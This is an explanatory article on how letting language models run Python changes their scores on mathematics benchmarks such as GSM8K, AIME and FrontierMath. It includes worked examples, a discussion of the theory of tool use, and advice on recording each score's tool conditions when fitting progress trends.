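# Code execution and mathematics benchmarks: how running programs raises scores, and how to fit trends across the change

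## What changes when a model may run code on a mathematics test

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text, one short piece at a time. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Many of the best-known benchmarks test mathematics, partly because a computer can easily check the answers. Since the early 2020s, developers have also given models code execution, in which the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model or serves directly as the answer. On many mathematics benchmarks, a model scores higher with code execution than it does text-only, when it generates its answer without running a program.

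Code execution makes progress over time harder to measure. A chart of the best scores on one test may combine models that did all their calculations in text with models that could run programs. When scores jump, some of the gain may come from running code.

### The same problem in text and in code

When a model answers a mathematics test in text alone, it usually writes out its reasoning steps in words before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 5.2% on school word problems when trained to state only the final answer, down from 20.6% with the steps included. But *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on harder contest problems,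 models did worse when they wrote out a solution first, apparently because they could not yet make good use of their own working.

A model that reasons in a chain of thought still has to do the arithmetic itself. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) proposed program-aided reasoning, in which the model writes its solution as a program and an interpreter, nearly always Python in this field, runs the program to do the calculation. In one of the paper's examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the model must work out how much money she has left. The middle column below shows a typical chain of thought for this problem, and the right-hand column shows the paper's program.

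| Step | Text-only, with chain of thought | Program-aided |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | Olivia starts with $23. | `money_initial = 23` |
| Purchase | She buys five bagels at $3 each. | `bagels = 5` and `bagel_cost = 3` |
| Cost | 5 × 3 = 15, so she spends $15. | `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` |
| Remainder | 23 − 15 = 8 | `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` |
| Answer | The answer is 8. | `answer = money_left` |

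Both solutions reach the answer 8. In the text version, the model has to generate the numbers 15 and 8 itself. The program contains neither number, because Python computes them when it runs. The model still has to understand the problem. If it had written a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, Python would have returned the wrong answer, 15.

Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing. They noted that one could also run it piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, as later systems routinely do. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between text and code and reads each result before continuing, so it can test a guess on small cases or notice that a formula gives nonsense.

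The way models come to use tools has also changed. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides this history into stages. In 2022 and 2023, researchers mostly got finished models to use tools by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers then began to train models on records of tool use, and since about 2024 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever led to a good outcome. A current model that writes Python during a test may therefore have practiced this a great deal.

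A model always connects to the interpreter through other software, called the scaffold, which passes the problem to the model, runs its tool calls and collects its answer. Scaffolds differ, and so do the libraries, time limits and numbers of attempts that testers allow. A model's tool condition is the full statement of what it could use during a test. The phrase "with Python" is shorthand that seldom describes the tool condition completely.

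### Seven tests

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI paid freelance writers to compose. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and has a number as its answer. Even the first published GSM8K scores were not strictly text-only. The team trained its models to mark their calculations, and whenever a model wrote a marked expression at test time, software evaluated it in Python and inserted the result in place of the digits the model would have produced.

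GSM-HARD is a variant of GSM8K that Gao and colleagues made by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. They did this because about half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which makes the arithmetic unusually easy. They used the new set to compare programs with chains of thought, so testing code execution was part of its original purpose.

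Hendrycks and colleagues built the MATH benchmark from 12,500 American high-school competition problems. Each has a final answer in a marked box, which a grading program compares with the key. They tested models without tools, and also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour to work by hand. The strongest student, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, got 18 right and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors, so a calculator might have raised even that score by ten percentage points.

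Two of the other tests are live competitions for school students, and both forbid calculators. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), has 15 questions in three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, according to MAA's *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)*. The MAA manual for competition managers permits only blank scratch paper, rulers, compasses and erasers. HMMT is a tournament that students at Harvard and MIT write and run. Its individual tests have ten problems in 50 minutes, and each answer is a single value, according to HMMT's *Testing Information*. The rules for its February tournament (HMMT, 2025) require exact, simplified answers and exclude calculators, slide rules, abaci and "any other computational aids". Models now take these tests with and without Python, and people disagree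 about what an AIME score with Python means.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level mathematics that the research institute Epoch AI built with over 70 mathematicians (*Thinking Machines*, 2025). Professors and postdocs wrote its hardest part, Tier 4, as short research projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits its answer as a small Python function that returns a number or a symbolic expression, and it may run Python while it works. Code execution is therefore standard, and Epoch AI's ordinary results include no text-only baseline. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters when an OpenAI model ranks first.

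*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers many subjects but gives particular weight to mathematics. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. In the original set-up, models were prompted to give their reasoning and then a final answer, with no mention of tools. The organisers tried each question on several leading models before accepting it, and rejected it if the models could answer it. This filtering partly explains the low scores at launch, and it means that any trend line for HLE starts from an artificially low point.

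### Where the best scores stand

Top scores on AIME are now too close to the maximum to separate the models. Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, covers the 60 questions in the 2024 and 2025 papers, with eight runs of each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result in April 2026, 98.13%, with a prompt that contained only the question and an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The median student has historically answered four to six of a paper's 15 questions correctly. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated.

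FrontierMath fell later and much faster. In September 2025 no model had reached 25% on it; OpenAI's GPT-5 came closest with 24.83%, a figure that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes from Epoch AI. On Tier 4 the best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) then reported 23 problems out of 48, or 48%, for a system that worked with its own tools and no limit on calls to the model. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, had scored 97.6% on the corrected edition of the tier, which fits 40 right out of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

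The launch scores on HLE were 8.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 13.4% for its o3-mini, which was scored only on the questions without pictures. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Evaluators have since begun to move away from the original set. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models, lists it as a legacy evaluation in its method statement, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

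The same legacy list includes AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, but not GSM8K. None of the seven tests appear among the launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra that the blogger thezvi listed in late 2026 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Up-to-date records for GSM8K, GSM-HARD, MATH and HMMT are correspondingly hard to find. These tests are now useful mostly for their past scores, which cover the period when models changed from text to code.

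### Fitting a trend

Fitting a trend means choosing a simple curve, often a straight line, that passes as close as possible to a set of scores plotted against time or model size. The slope gives a rate of progress, and extending the line gives a forecast. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extended such a line and estimated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to score 40% on MATH. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a score of 80% on GSM8K would take 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times the size of the largest model they tested, and called the extrapolation naive. A year later Gao and colleagues passed 80% on GSM8K with a far smaller model by using programs and a majority vote over 40 attempts. Both lines described what happens when models grow and the method stays the same, but the method also changed, partly through the use of an interpreter.

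Straight lines also have trouble with percentages, since a score cannot pass 100%. Progress that looks steady in the middle of the scale must flatten near the top, whatever the models are doing. Analysts therefore often convert scores to logits. For a score *p*, written as a number between 0 and 1, the logit is

logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ),

the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes 0, higher scores become positive numbers without an upper limit, and lower scores become negative.

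Three AIME scores from the Vals AI table show how the choice of scale changes the apparent trend. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 71.46%; GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 93.37%; and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 98.13%. The scores rose by 21.9 percentage points in the first eight months and 4.8 in the next six, so progress seems to have slowed to less than a third of its earlier pace. In logits, the scores are 0.92, 2.64 and 3.96, a gain of about 0.22 a month over both periods, with no slowdown. These three models were hand-picked, so they don't establish the overall trend on AIME.

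Converting scores to logits magnifies small differences near 100%. Each Vals AI score is based on 480 answers, so one more correct answer adds about 0.11 logits at 98%, or half a month of progress at the rate above, but less than 0.01 at 50%. Faulty problems also distort trends near 100%, where a fitted line may reflect errors in the test rather than changes in the models' ability. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of GSM8K problems contain errors or ambiguities that spoil them, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath in June 2026.

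### What the analyst has to decide

Suppose the best text-only scores on a test rise steadily for two years, and every new entry after that can use Python. The trend predicts 50% for the next model, but that model scores 70%. If later scores keep rising at the old rate from this higher level, the series has had a level shift, a one-time jump that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. The shape of the series doesn't show whether Python, the new model or both caused the jump, because they arrived together.

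A paired comparison, in which the same model takes the same problems with and without code execution, can help. The tool gain is the score with code execution minus the text-only score. If the model in the example scores 55% text-only, its tool gain is 15 points, which leaves 5 of the 20 unexpected points as progress beyond the trend. Without a paired comparison, the analyst has to use another model's tool gain and assume that it applies to this one.

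The comparison is less clear on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where the interpreter was available throughout but other conditions changed. Both the models and the problem set changed between the 5% and 97.6% scores, and the 48% score in between came from a system with different tools and no cap on its use of the model. Recording only whether Python was available would not have shown any of these differences.

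The subtraction also assumes that both scores measure the same construct, which is the ability a test is meant to measure. Measurement invariance means that models with equal ability have equal expected scores under both conditions of a test. For tool access, this must hold after allowing for any general difference in difficulty between the conditions, because otherwise any tool gain would count as a violation. If two models reason equally well about a contest problem but one is a much better programmer, they may tie in the text-only condition while the better programmer scores higher with Python. Whether the Python scores measure mathematical ability more accurately or measure something else depends on the purpose of the test. If they measure something else, no fixed share of the 20 points in the earlier example can be attributed to progress.

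## How running code lets a model solve more problems

How much of the work an interpreter can take over depends on how a tester connects it to the model. Some early systems only corrected the arithmetic inside a written solution. Current models can run a program, look at the result, change their approach and run another. The gain in score depends partly on the form of access and on what it left for the model to do.

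### From a calculator to a trained habit

The weakest form of code execution is the calculator that Cobbe and colleagues used in their GSM8K tests. When the model marked a calculation, the calculator ran it in Python and inserted the result in place of the model's own digits. If Python returned an error or took too long, the model generated the digits itself. The calculator handled one expression at a time, so the model still had to choose every operation. In one published sample, the model had to work out how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kg a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kg a day. The answer is 147 kg. A model with 175 billion parameters left out the number of dogs. It correctly calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21, added them, and answered 56.

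In program-aided reasoning, Python does the whole calculation, including loops and stored values, which removes a common source of error. Gao and colleagues compared 25 chains of thought on GSM-HARD with those for the same questions with small numbers. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of failure. The model still has to turn the words into data. One of their example questions lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. Python adds up the quantities, but the model has to include the cauliflower and leave out the fridges. Because the program runs only once, at the end, the model also has to write it without feedback from error messages or absurd results.

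Feeding the results back to the model removes that restriction. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to write some reasoning, then write a program, then read its output, with at most three runs before the final answer. A model that sees the output can repair a broken program, but it has to recognise that something went wrong and work out what to compute next. Without the written reasoning, the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH fell from 44.6% to 36.8%. Its accuracy fell from 31.0% to 14.7% in precalculus but hardly changed in counting and probability.

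Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model learns when to call the interpreter. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, used a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The reward doesn't specify when or why to run code, so the model learns useful habits only because they lead to correct answers more often. In their comparison, the models that used code better more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the target, while strong and weak models alike broke problems into smaller parts. Training on examples of these behaviours improved two of the three models they tried.

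Models that reason well in text don't automatically use an interpreter well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, gave one to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly to reason in words. With a one-line hint at the start of its reasoning, the model wrote code on 90% of problems, up from 50%. But it often worked through a long calculation in words before running any code, and then rechecked Python's results by hand. The researchers inserted corrective hints into 30 solutions where these habits appeared, and trained models on the resulting solutions. They also trained small models with reinforcement learning, applying a slight penalty when every program in an attempt failed. A penalty five times as large lowered performance, perhaps because it discouraged the models from experimenting.

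Even with the most powerful form of access, the model, not the interpreter, must reason before a tool call, construct the request, interpret the result and synthesize afterwards. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that success in long runs may depend on any of these steps.

### One AIME problem, solved both ways

A short program can replace much of the mathematics in Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME I. The answer is the remainder when *N* is divided by 1000, where *N* is the number of ordered triples of positive integers (*a*, *b*, *c*), each at most 3⁶ = 729, for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 3⁷ = 2187. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* listed this problem among the few contest problems that no model had yet solved, and noted that a Python script makes it easy.

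There are 729³ triples, about 387 million. A program could test them all, but in plain Python that would probably take a minute or more, and a test's time limit might stop it. A table of remainders is much faster:

```python
from collections import Counter

M = 3**7
cubes = [a**3 % M for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1)]
table = Counter(cubes)      # how often each remainder occurs
N = sum(table[-(r + s) % M] for r in cubes for s in cubes)
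print(N, N % 1000)          # prints 885735 735
```

The program divides each cube by 2187 and counts how often each remainder occurs. For every pair (*a*, *b*), it looks up how many values of *c* make the sum a multiple of 2187. There are 729² = 531,441 pairs, which a computer can process in about a second or less.

A contestant with pencil and paper needs some number theory. The solution below follows the one in *2025 AIME I Problem 15*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, but splits the last case in two.

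The cube of a multiple of 3 leaves remainder 0 on division by 9, and any other cube leaves 1 or 8, where 8 is equivalent to −1. If none of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, the remainders add up to ±1 ± 1 ± 1, so the sum of the cubes can't be a multiple of 9. If exactly two are multiples of 3, the remainders add up to ±1, so the sum can't be a multiple of 9 either. So either exactly one of the numbers is a multiple of 3, or all three are.

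Suppose only *c* is a multiple of 3. There are 243 choices for *c* and 486 for *a*, and *b*³ must then leave the same remainder as −(*a*³ + *c*³) on division by 2187. Exactly one *b* does this. To see why, take two different numbers *b* and *d* up to 729, neither a multiple of 3, and suppose that their cubes leave the same remainder. Then *b* − *d* is a multiple of 3, and

*b*³ − *d*³ = (*b* − *d*)(*b*² + *bd* + *d*²).

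The second factor has exactly one factor of 3, so *b* − *d* must be a multiple of 3⁶, which is impossible for two different numbers in this range. The 486 possible values of *b* therefore give 486 different remainders. Exactly 486 remainders below 2187 are one more or one less than a multiple of 9, so each of them occurs once. The required remainder is one of these, because *c*³ is a multiple of 27, so exactly one value of *b* gives it. Since any of the three numbers could be the multiple of 3, this case gives 3 × 243 × 486 triples.

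If all three are multiples of 3, then *a* = 3*x*, *b* = 3*y* and *c* = 3*z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are at most 243. After dividing by 27, *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ must be a multiple of 81. If *x*, *y* and *z* are not all multiples of 3, the same argument applies, except that a cube's remainder on division by 81 fixes its root only up to multiples of 27, so there are nine choices for the last number. If they are all multiples of 3, dividing by 27 again leaves three numbers up to 81 whose cubes must add up to a multiple of 3. This happens exactly when the numbers themselves add up to a multiple of 3, so the first two can take any value and a third of the values work for the last.

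| Case | Number of triples |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of *a*, *b*, *c* is a multiple of 3 | 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 |
| All are multiples of 3, exactly one is a multiple of 9 | 3 × 81 × 162 × 9 = 354,294 |
| All are multiples of 9 | 81 × 81 × 27 = 177,147 |
| Total | 885,735 |

The contest answer is 735.

Someone can write the program knowing only what a remainder is and how to count with a table, and with enough running time they can do without the table. They don't need to know how cubes behave when divided by 9, why each remainder has a single cube root, or how to reduce the problem to a smaller copy of itself.

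A program can also help produce a correct answer from a flawed derivation. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 15*, a wiki page for contest students, includes a derivation of *N* = 3¹¹ = 177,147 that a note on the page attributes to ChatGPT. Another contributor ran a simple program and found that this result was too small by a factor of five, so the person who had posted the derivation multiplied by five at the end. The final answer is now correct and would get full marks from a grader that checks only the integer, but the argument still has a gap.

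### Why text alone runs out of room

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to prove that an interpreter expands what a model can do. Their basic object is a trajectory, the complete record of an attempt, including any programs and their outputs. For a model that assigns probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to trajectory *y* on problem *x*, the support is the set of trajectories it could ever produce:

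supp(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) > 0 }.

A trajectory that turns up once in a trillion attempts is useless in practice, so the paper also defines the empirical support, supp<sub>ε</sub>(*p*), which contains only trajectories whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

Lin and Xu were motivated by an earlier theorem about text-only models by Fang Wu and colleagues. It holds that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make existing trajectories more or less likely, but can't create one whose probability was zero. Lin and Xu's first theorem is meant to show that a tool breaks this limit. They claim that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of the model with the tool includes all of the text-only model's and more.

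For the "everything" part, they point out that a model with a tool can produce any text-only trajectory by never calling the tool. For the "something more", they use a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Suppose a solution *y*\* has to contain the oracle's output. A model with access to the oracle calls it and copies the string. A text-only model has to guess, and succeeds once in 2<sup>*m*</sup> tries. If the two are otherwise identical, then

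*q*<sub>text</sub>(*y*\* | *x*) = *p*<sub>tool</sub>(*y*\* | *x*) × 2<sup>−*m*</sup>.

With *m* = 20, a solution that the model produces half the time with the tool would appear about once in two million text-only attempts. Under any threshold between those two probabilities, the model with the tool counts as able to produce the solution and the text-only model does not.

Unlike a random oracle's answers, the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, and even a blind guess on AIME has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Lin and Xu's second argument is closer to practice. It concerns the limited number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model can read and write per problem.

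A loop that checks every number from 1 to *N* takes a few dozen tokens to write, however large *N* is. Describing each check in words takes a number of tokens proportional to *N*. For a system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, one library call replaces a written elimination whose length grows at least as fast as *n*², or as *n*³ if the model writes out every operation. On Problem 15, a model that followed the table method in words and used only ten tokens for each pair would need about 5.3 million tokens, more than 300 times the 16,384-token limit on responses in Lin and Xu's experiments.

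Formally, they define a strategy as a class of trajectories that use the same core algorithm. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of *B* tokens if the model has a non-zero chance of carrying it out using at most *B* tokens. This count includes the prompt, the model's own text, and everything passed to and from the tool. Their second theorem is that, for large enough problems, the strategies feasible for a text-only model are a strict subset of those feasible with a tool.

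### Where the theorems stop

Both proofs assume that the model can always ignore its tool. Even if the system allows this, training can lead a model to use Python when plain reasoning would have worked better, and a tester's prompt can require it to use the tool. Gou and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored 80.8% on GSM8K with a chain of thought and 78.6% when prompted to answer with programs.

The first theorem also has a gap. Lin and Xu prove the inclusion for plain support, where any probability above zero counts, but then state it for support above a threshold. For example, a text-only model might find a certain solution in 2% of attempts. If the model with an interpreter works without code in only a tenth of its attempts, and is otherwise unchanged in those, the same text-only solution appears in 0.2% of attempts. A threshold of 1% then excludes it from the empirical support, even though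 its probability is still above zero. The inclusion would hold if the threshold were so high that no text-only trajectory passed it, but only because the text-only set would be empty.

The proof of the second theorem establishes only that, for any given budget, some problems are too large to simulate in words within it. The theorem's wording puts the problem size before the budget, which wrongly implies that a single size is too large for every budget. A large enough budget will hold the whole simulation of any fixed problem. An AIME problem doesn't grow, so a text-only model's disadvantage on it can shrink as developers allow longer responses.

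More importantly for interpreting scores, a model with larger feasible support can use more strategies but won't necessarily answer more benchmark questions correctly. Checking 531,441 pairs in words would far exceed the token budget, but the solution by cases fits on a page and gives the same number. The theorem rules out one method for a text-only model, but others may still work. Its comparison also leaves out prompt tokens and running time. If the prompt contains the million coefficients of a system with 1,000 unknowns, counting those tokens would put both models over a small budget. Running time might stop a program from testing all 387 million triples, but a token budget doesn't measure it.

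A more modest argument still holds. Code makes long searches and calculations feasible with limited tokens, which should help most on problems where every short solution requires an idea the model doesn't have. Finding out how often such problems occur requires experiments.

### What happened when models had many attempts

Through reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, to use Python. They compared it with a text-only model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems with answers that software can check. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Testing with a large *k* shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, even if it seldom does.

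| Test | 1 attempt, with Python | 1 attempt, text-only | 256 attempts, with Python | 256 attempts, text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The model with Python led at every reported value of *k*. On a single attempt, the gap was 15 to 17 percentage points on all three tests. With 256 attempts, it narrowed to 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025, or two and three problems out of 30. Luck also raises AIME scores at such high values of *k*, since 256 random guesses would include the right answer to about 23% of problems.

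Omni-MATH-512 gives firmer evidence, because the gap stayed near 14 points. With 256 attempts each, the model with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only model never solved (15.4% of the set) and missed about nine that the text-only model did solve (1.8%). Some of those losses may be due to chance, but they are also consistent with a trained model not always keeping its old abilities.

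These differences don't isolate the gain from the tool. The text-only results appear to come from the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra reinforcement learning that the other model received. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version in the same way, but they don't say that this comparison uses it. Some of the single-attempt gap may therefore come from the training. They cite evidence that text-only reinforcement learning often fails to raise pass@*k* at high *k*, which makes training a less likely explanation for the gap at 256 attempts but doesn't rule it out. The limit of 16,384 tokens may also have cut off more of the text-only solutions than of those that used code.

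Lin and Xu then asked whether Python helped only on problems that are really programming exercises. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each Omni-MATH problem for "algorithmic friendliness" on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means that a textbook algorithm solves the problem almost as stated, a 3 means that computation works after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 means that computation can't solve it. The model with Python had its largest lead on problems rated 4 or above, but it was still about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts on problems rated from 1 to 2.5.

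They conclude that the interpreter is more than a calculator. The result fits that view, but the difference in training could also matter most in the low-rated group, since direct computation should help least there. The ratings also have a weakness, because Gemini was given the idea of a solution along with each problem, and a problem can have both an elegant solution and a brute-force one. A rater who saw only the hand solution to Problem 15 might well underrate how easily a program can solve it.

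### How the models used the interpreter

Lin and Xu read the model's solutions and describe three patterns of code use. In the simplest, the model chooses a method and then uses code for the tedious calculation. In one triangle problem, for example, it planned the geometry and used Python for the coordinates and vectors. This prevents arithmetic slips in long calculations, much as a calculator does.

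In another pattern, the model uses mathematics to turn a problem into one that a program can search. One question concerns polygons with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of length *b*, drawn inside a circle of radius *a* + *b*, and asks for how many pairs (*m*, *n*) up to 100 such a polygon exists with *a* and *b* different. The model set *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) and derived the condition

*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π.

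The model then wrote a program to search for a solution *x* for each of the 10,000 pairs, and answered with the program's count, 940. The program looked for sign changes in the left side minus π. A sign change guarantees a solution, but two solutions close together can leave no sign change, so the search alone doesn't prove the count is complete.

In the remaining pattern, the model experiments. One problem asked for the largest constant λ for which the roots of two cubic equations have a certain property. The model found √3 in a special case, used Python to compute the roots for several other choices of coefficients, and then turned to an algebraic argument. Lin and Xu regard searching and experimenting as new strategies, which a text-only model would need far too many tokens to imitate.

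In another experiment, they changed the training to reward early use of code in correct solutions. On AIME 2025, the model then wrote its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the last problem in the set, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy on the test as a whole didn't measurably change, which gives little support to the idea that a model solves more problems when it experiments more. Counting tool calls is therefore a poor way to judge how much a model gains from its tools.

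Access to an interpreter does not save tokens by itself. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a model trained on solutions with only the general hint to use Python had no significant advantage over plain chain of thought when tokens were scarce. More than two-thirds of its code verified results it had already reached in words. A model that learned from the corrective hints split its code about evenly between calculating and verifying. A version with 32 billion parameters, trained on just the 30 annotated solutions, used about 30% fewer tokens than its text-only counterpart at similar accuracy on AIME 2024. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the saving was about 50%.

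## Recording which tools each score allowed

Li and colleagues ran the tests themselves, so they could describe how their models used Python. Someone who collects published scores usually gets a number with a short label, such as "with Python" or "no tools", and sometimes no label. Each score needs a record of its tool condition before it can be used to fit a trend, and the record should note any details that nobody has published.

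### One row for each run

Each run should have its own row, where a run is one test of one model under one set of conditions. A model often has several scores on the same benchmark, and a table with one row per model forces the analyst to choose between them too early. For each score, the analyst should find the page that first reported it, usually the developer's announcement or the tester's results page, and copy the label word for word, with the date. The next step is to fill in these fields:

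| Field | What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | None, optional, or required by the prompt | A model with optional access may not use it |
| Libraries | Names and versions | One call to an algebra library can replace a long program |
| Time limit per call | Seconds, and the hardware if known | A short limit stops brute-force searches |
| Number of calls | Any cap on calls, and the total token budget | More calls leave room for experiments and corrections |
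| Web search | On or off, and any blocked sites | A search can find a useful theorem or the answer itself |
| Attempts and voting | Number of attempts, and how the tester chose the final answer | Extra attempts give a model more chances to be right |
| Who ran the test | Developer or outside tester, who paid, and who had seen the problems | A developer may use a private scaffold and more computing power |
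| Problem set | Edition, number of problems, public or private | Corrections and removals change the difficulty |

Small differences in these fields can decide whether a method works. For example, a 30-second limit would probably rule out the brute-force program for Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME I, but not the one that uses a table of remainders.

The row also needs the exact model version. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that its o3 model solved over 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and the problem set had changed in the meantime.

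The record also needs to note runs that failed for technical reasons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives xAI's Grok 4 a score of 2%, or one problem out of 48. But eight of the 48 runs hit network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally counted such runs as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

### When a field is unknown

If a field is unknown, the analyst should check the footnotes, the system card (the safety and testing document that developers publish with a model) and any sample logs. If the answer isn't there, the analyst should enter "not stated", never "none" or a blank.

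A missing tool condition can sometimes be inferred from the scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a family of models, lists scores on both parts of FrontierMath without a tool condition, although it labels other tests "no tools", "with tools" or "python tool". Four of the Tier 4 scores, 68.3%, 58.5%, 87.8% and 56.1%, match 28, 24, 36 and 23 right answers out of Epoch AI's 41 private problems. OpenAI had access to only 28 of the 48 private problems in the previous edition, so Epoch AI, whose scaffold provides Python, probably ran these tests. The interpreter field can then read "Python (inferred)", with the reason next to it.

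Analysts must not use a score to guess which tools it allowed. If they mark a score as "probably with Python" because it is surprisingly high, the data will later seem to show that Python raises scores.

If the tools allowed for a score remain unknown, the row should stay in the table but be left out of any comparison that depends on that field. For a trend, the analyst can fit the data twice, treating the score as text-only in one fit and as using code execution in the other. If the two fits lead to different conclusions, the published scores aren't enough to decide between them.

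### Epoch AI's scaffold for FrontierMath

FrontierMath suits this procedure because Epoch AI publishes its full prompt. The model gets one tool that runs Python and another that submits the answer. Each Python call can last up to 30 seconds on ordinary 2025 hardware, and the model receives only what its program prints. The Python tool is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls. A model that builds a large table in one call has to rebuild it in the next, or print the parts it needs and copy them into the new program.

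Programs can use Python's standard library and eight other libraries. NumPy and SciPy handle numerical work, SymPy handles symbolic algebra, and mpmath and gmpy2 calculate with very high precision. The other three cover networks (NetworkX), finite fields (galois) and *p*-adic numbers (pyadic). The prompt offers no web search.

It also sets no limit on the number of calls, but it gives the model a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the scaffold makes the model submit an answer in its next message. The Python function that the model submits as its answer may run for up to 30 seconds, so the model can leave the last calculation to the grader's computer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing.

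On November 13, 2025, Epoch AI increased the benchmark's token budget tenfold because models were running out increasingly often. It reran only a selection of recent, strong models, so older scores mostly reflect the smaller budget. The benchmark's version number rose to 1.1.0 with the change, and anyone fitting a trend across that date should record it.

Scores can also change without a new run. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and regraded the old answers, which gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Each Tier 4 problem counts for about two percentage points. The June 2026 edition corrected 135 problems and removed 12, but Epoch AI kept the same prompt and tools.

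Some of Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores came from outside this scaffold. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems by hand when a model was available only through an app. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports record scores of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4 for a Google model that could search the web as well as run code. Epoch AI allows searches because the problems are private and looking up papers is legitimate research, but a list of the tools allowed still has to include web search.

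Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, one in the web app with search and one on the usual scaffold. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so only four were the same. A table listing only the 13% score would make the runs look identical.

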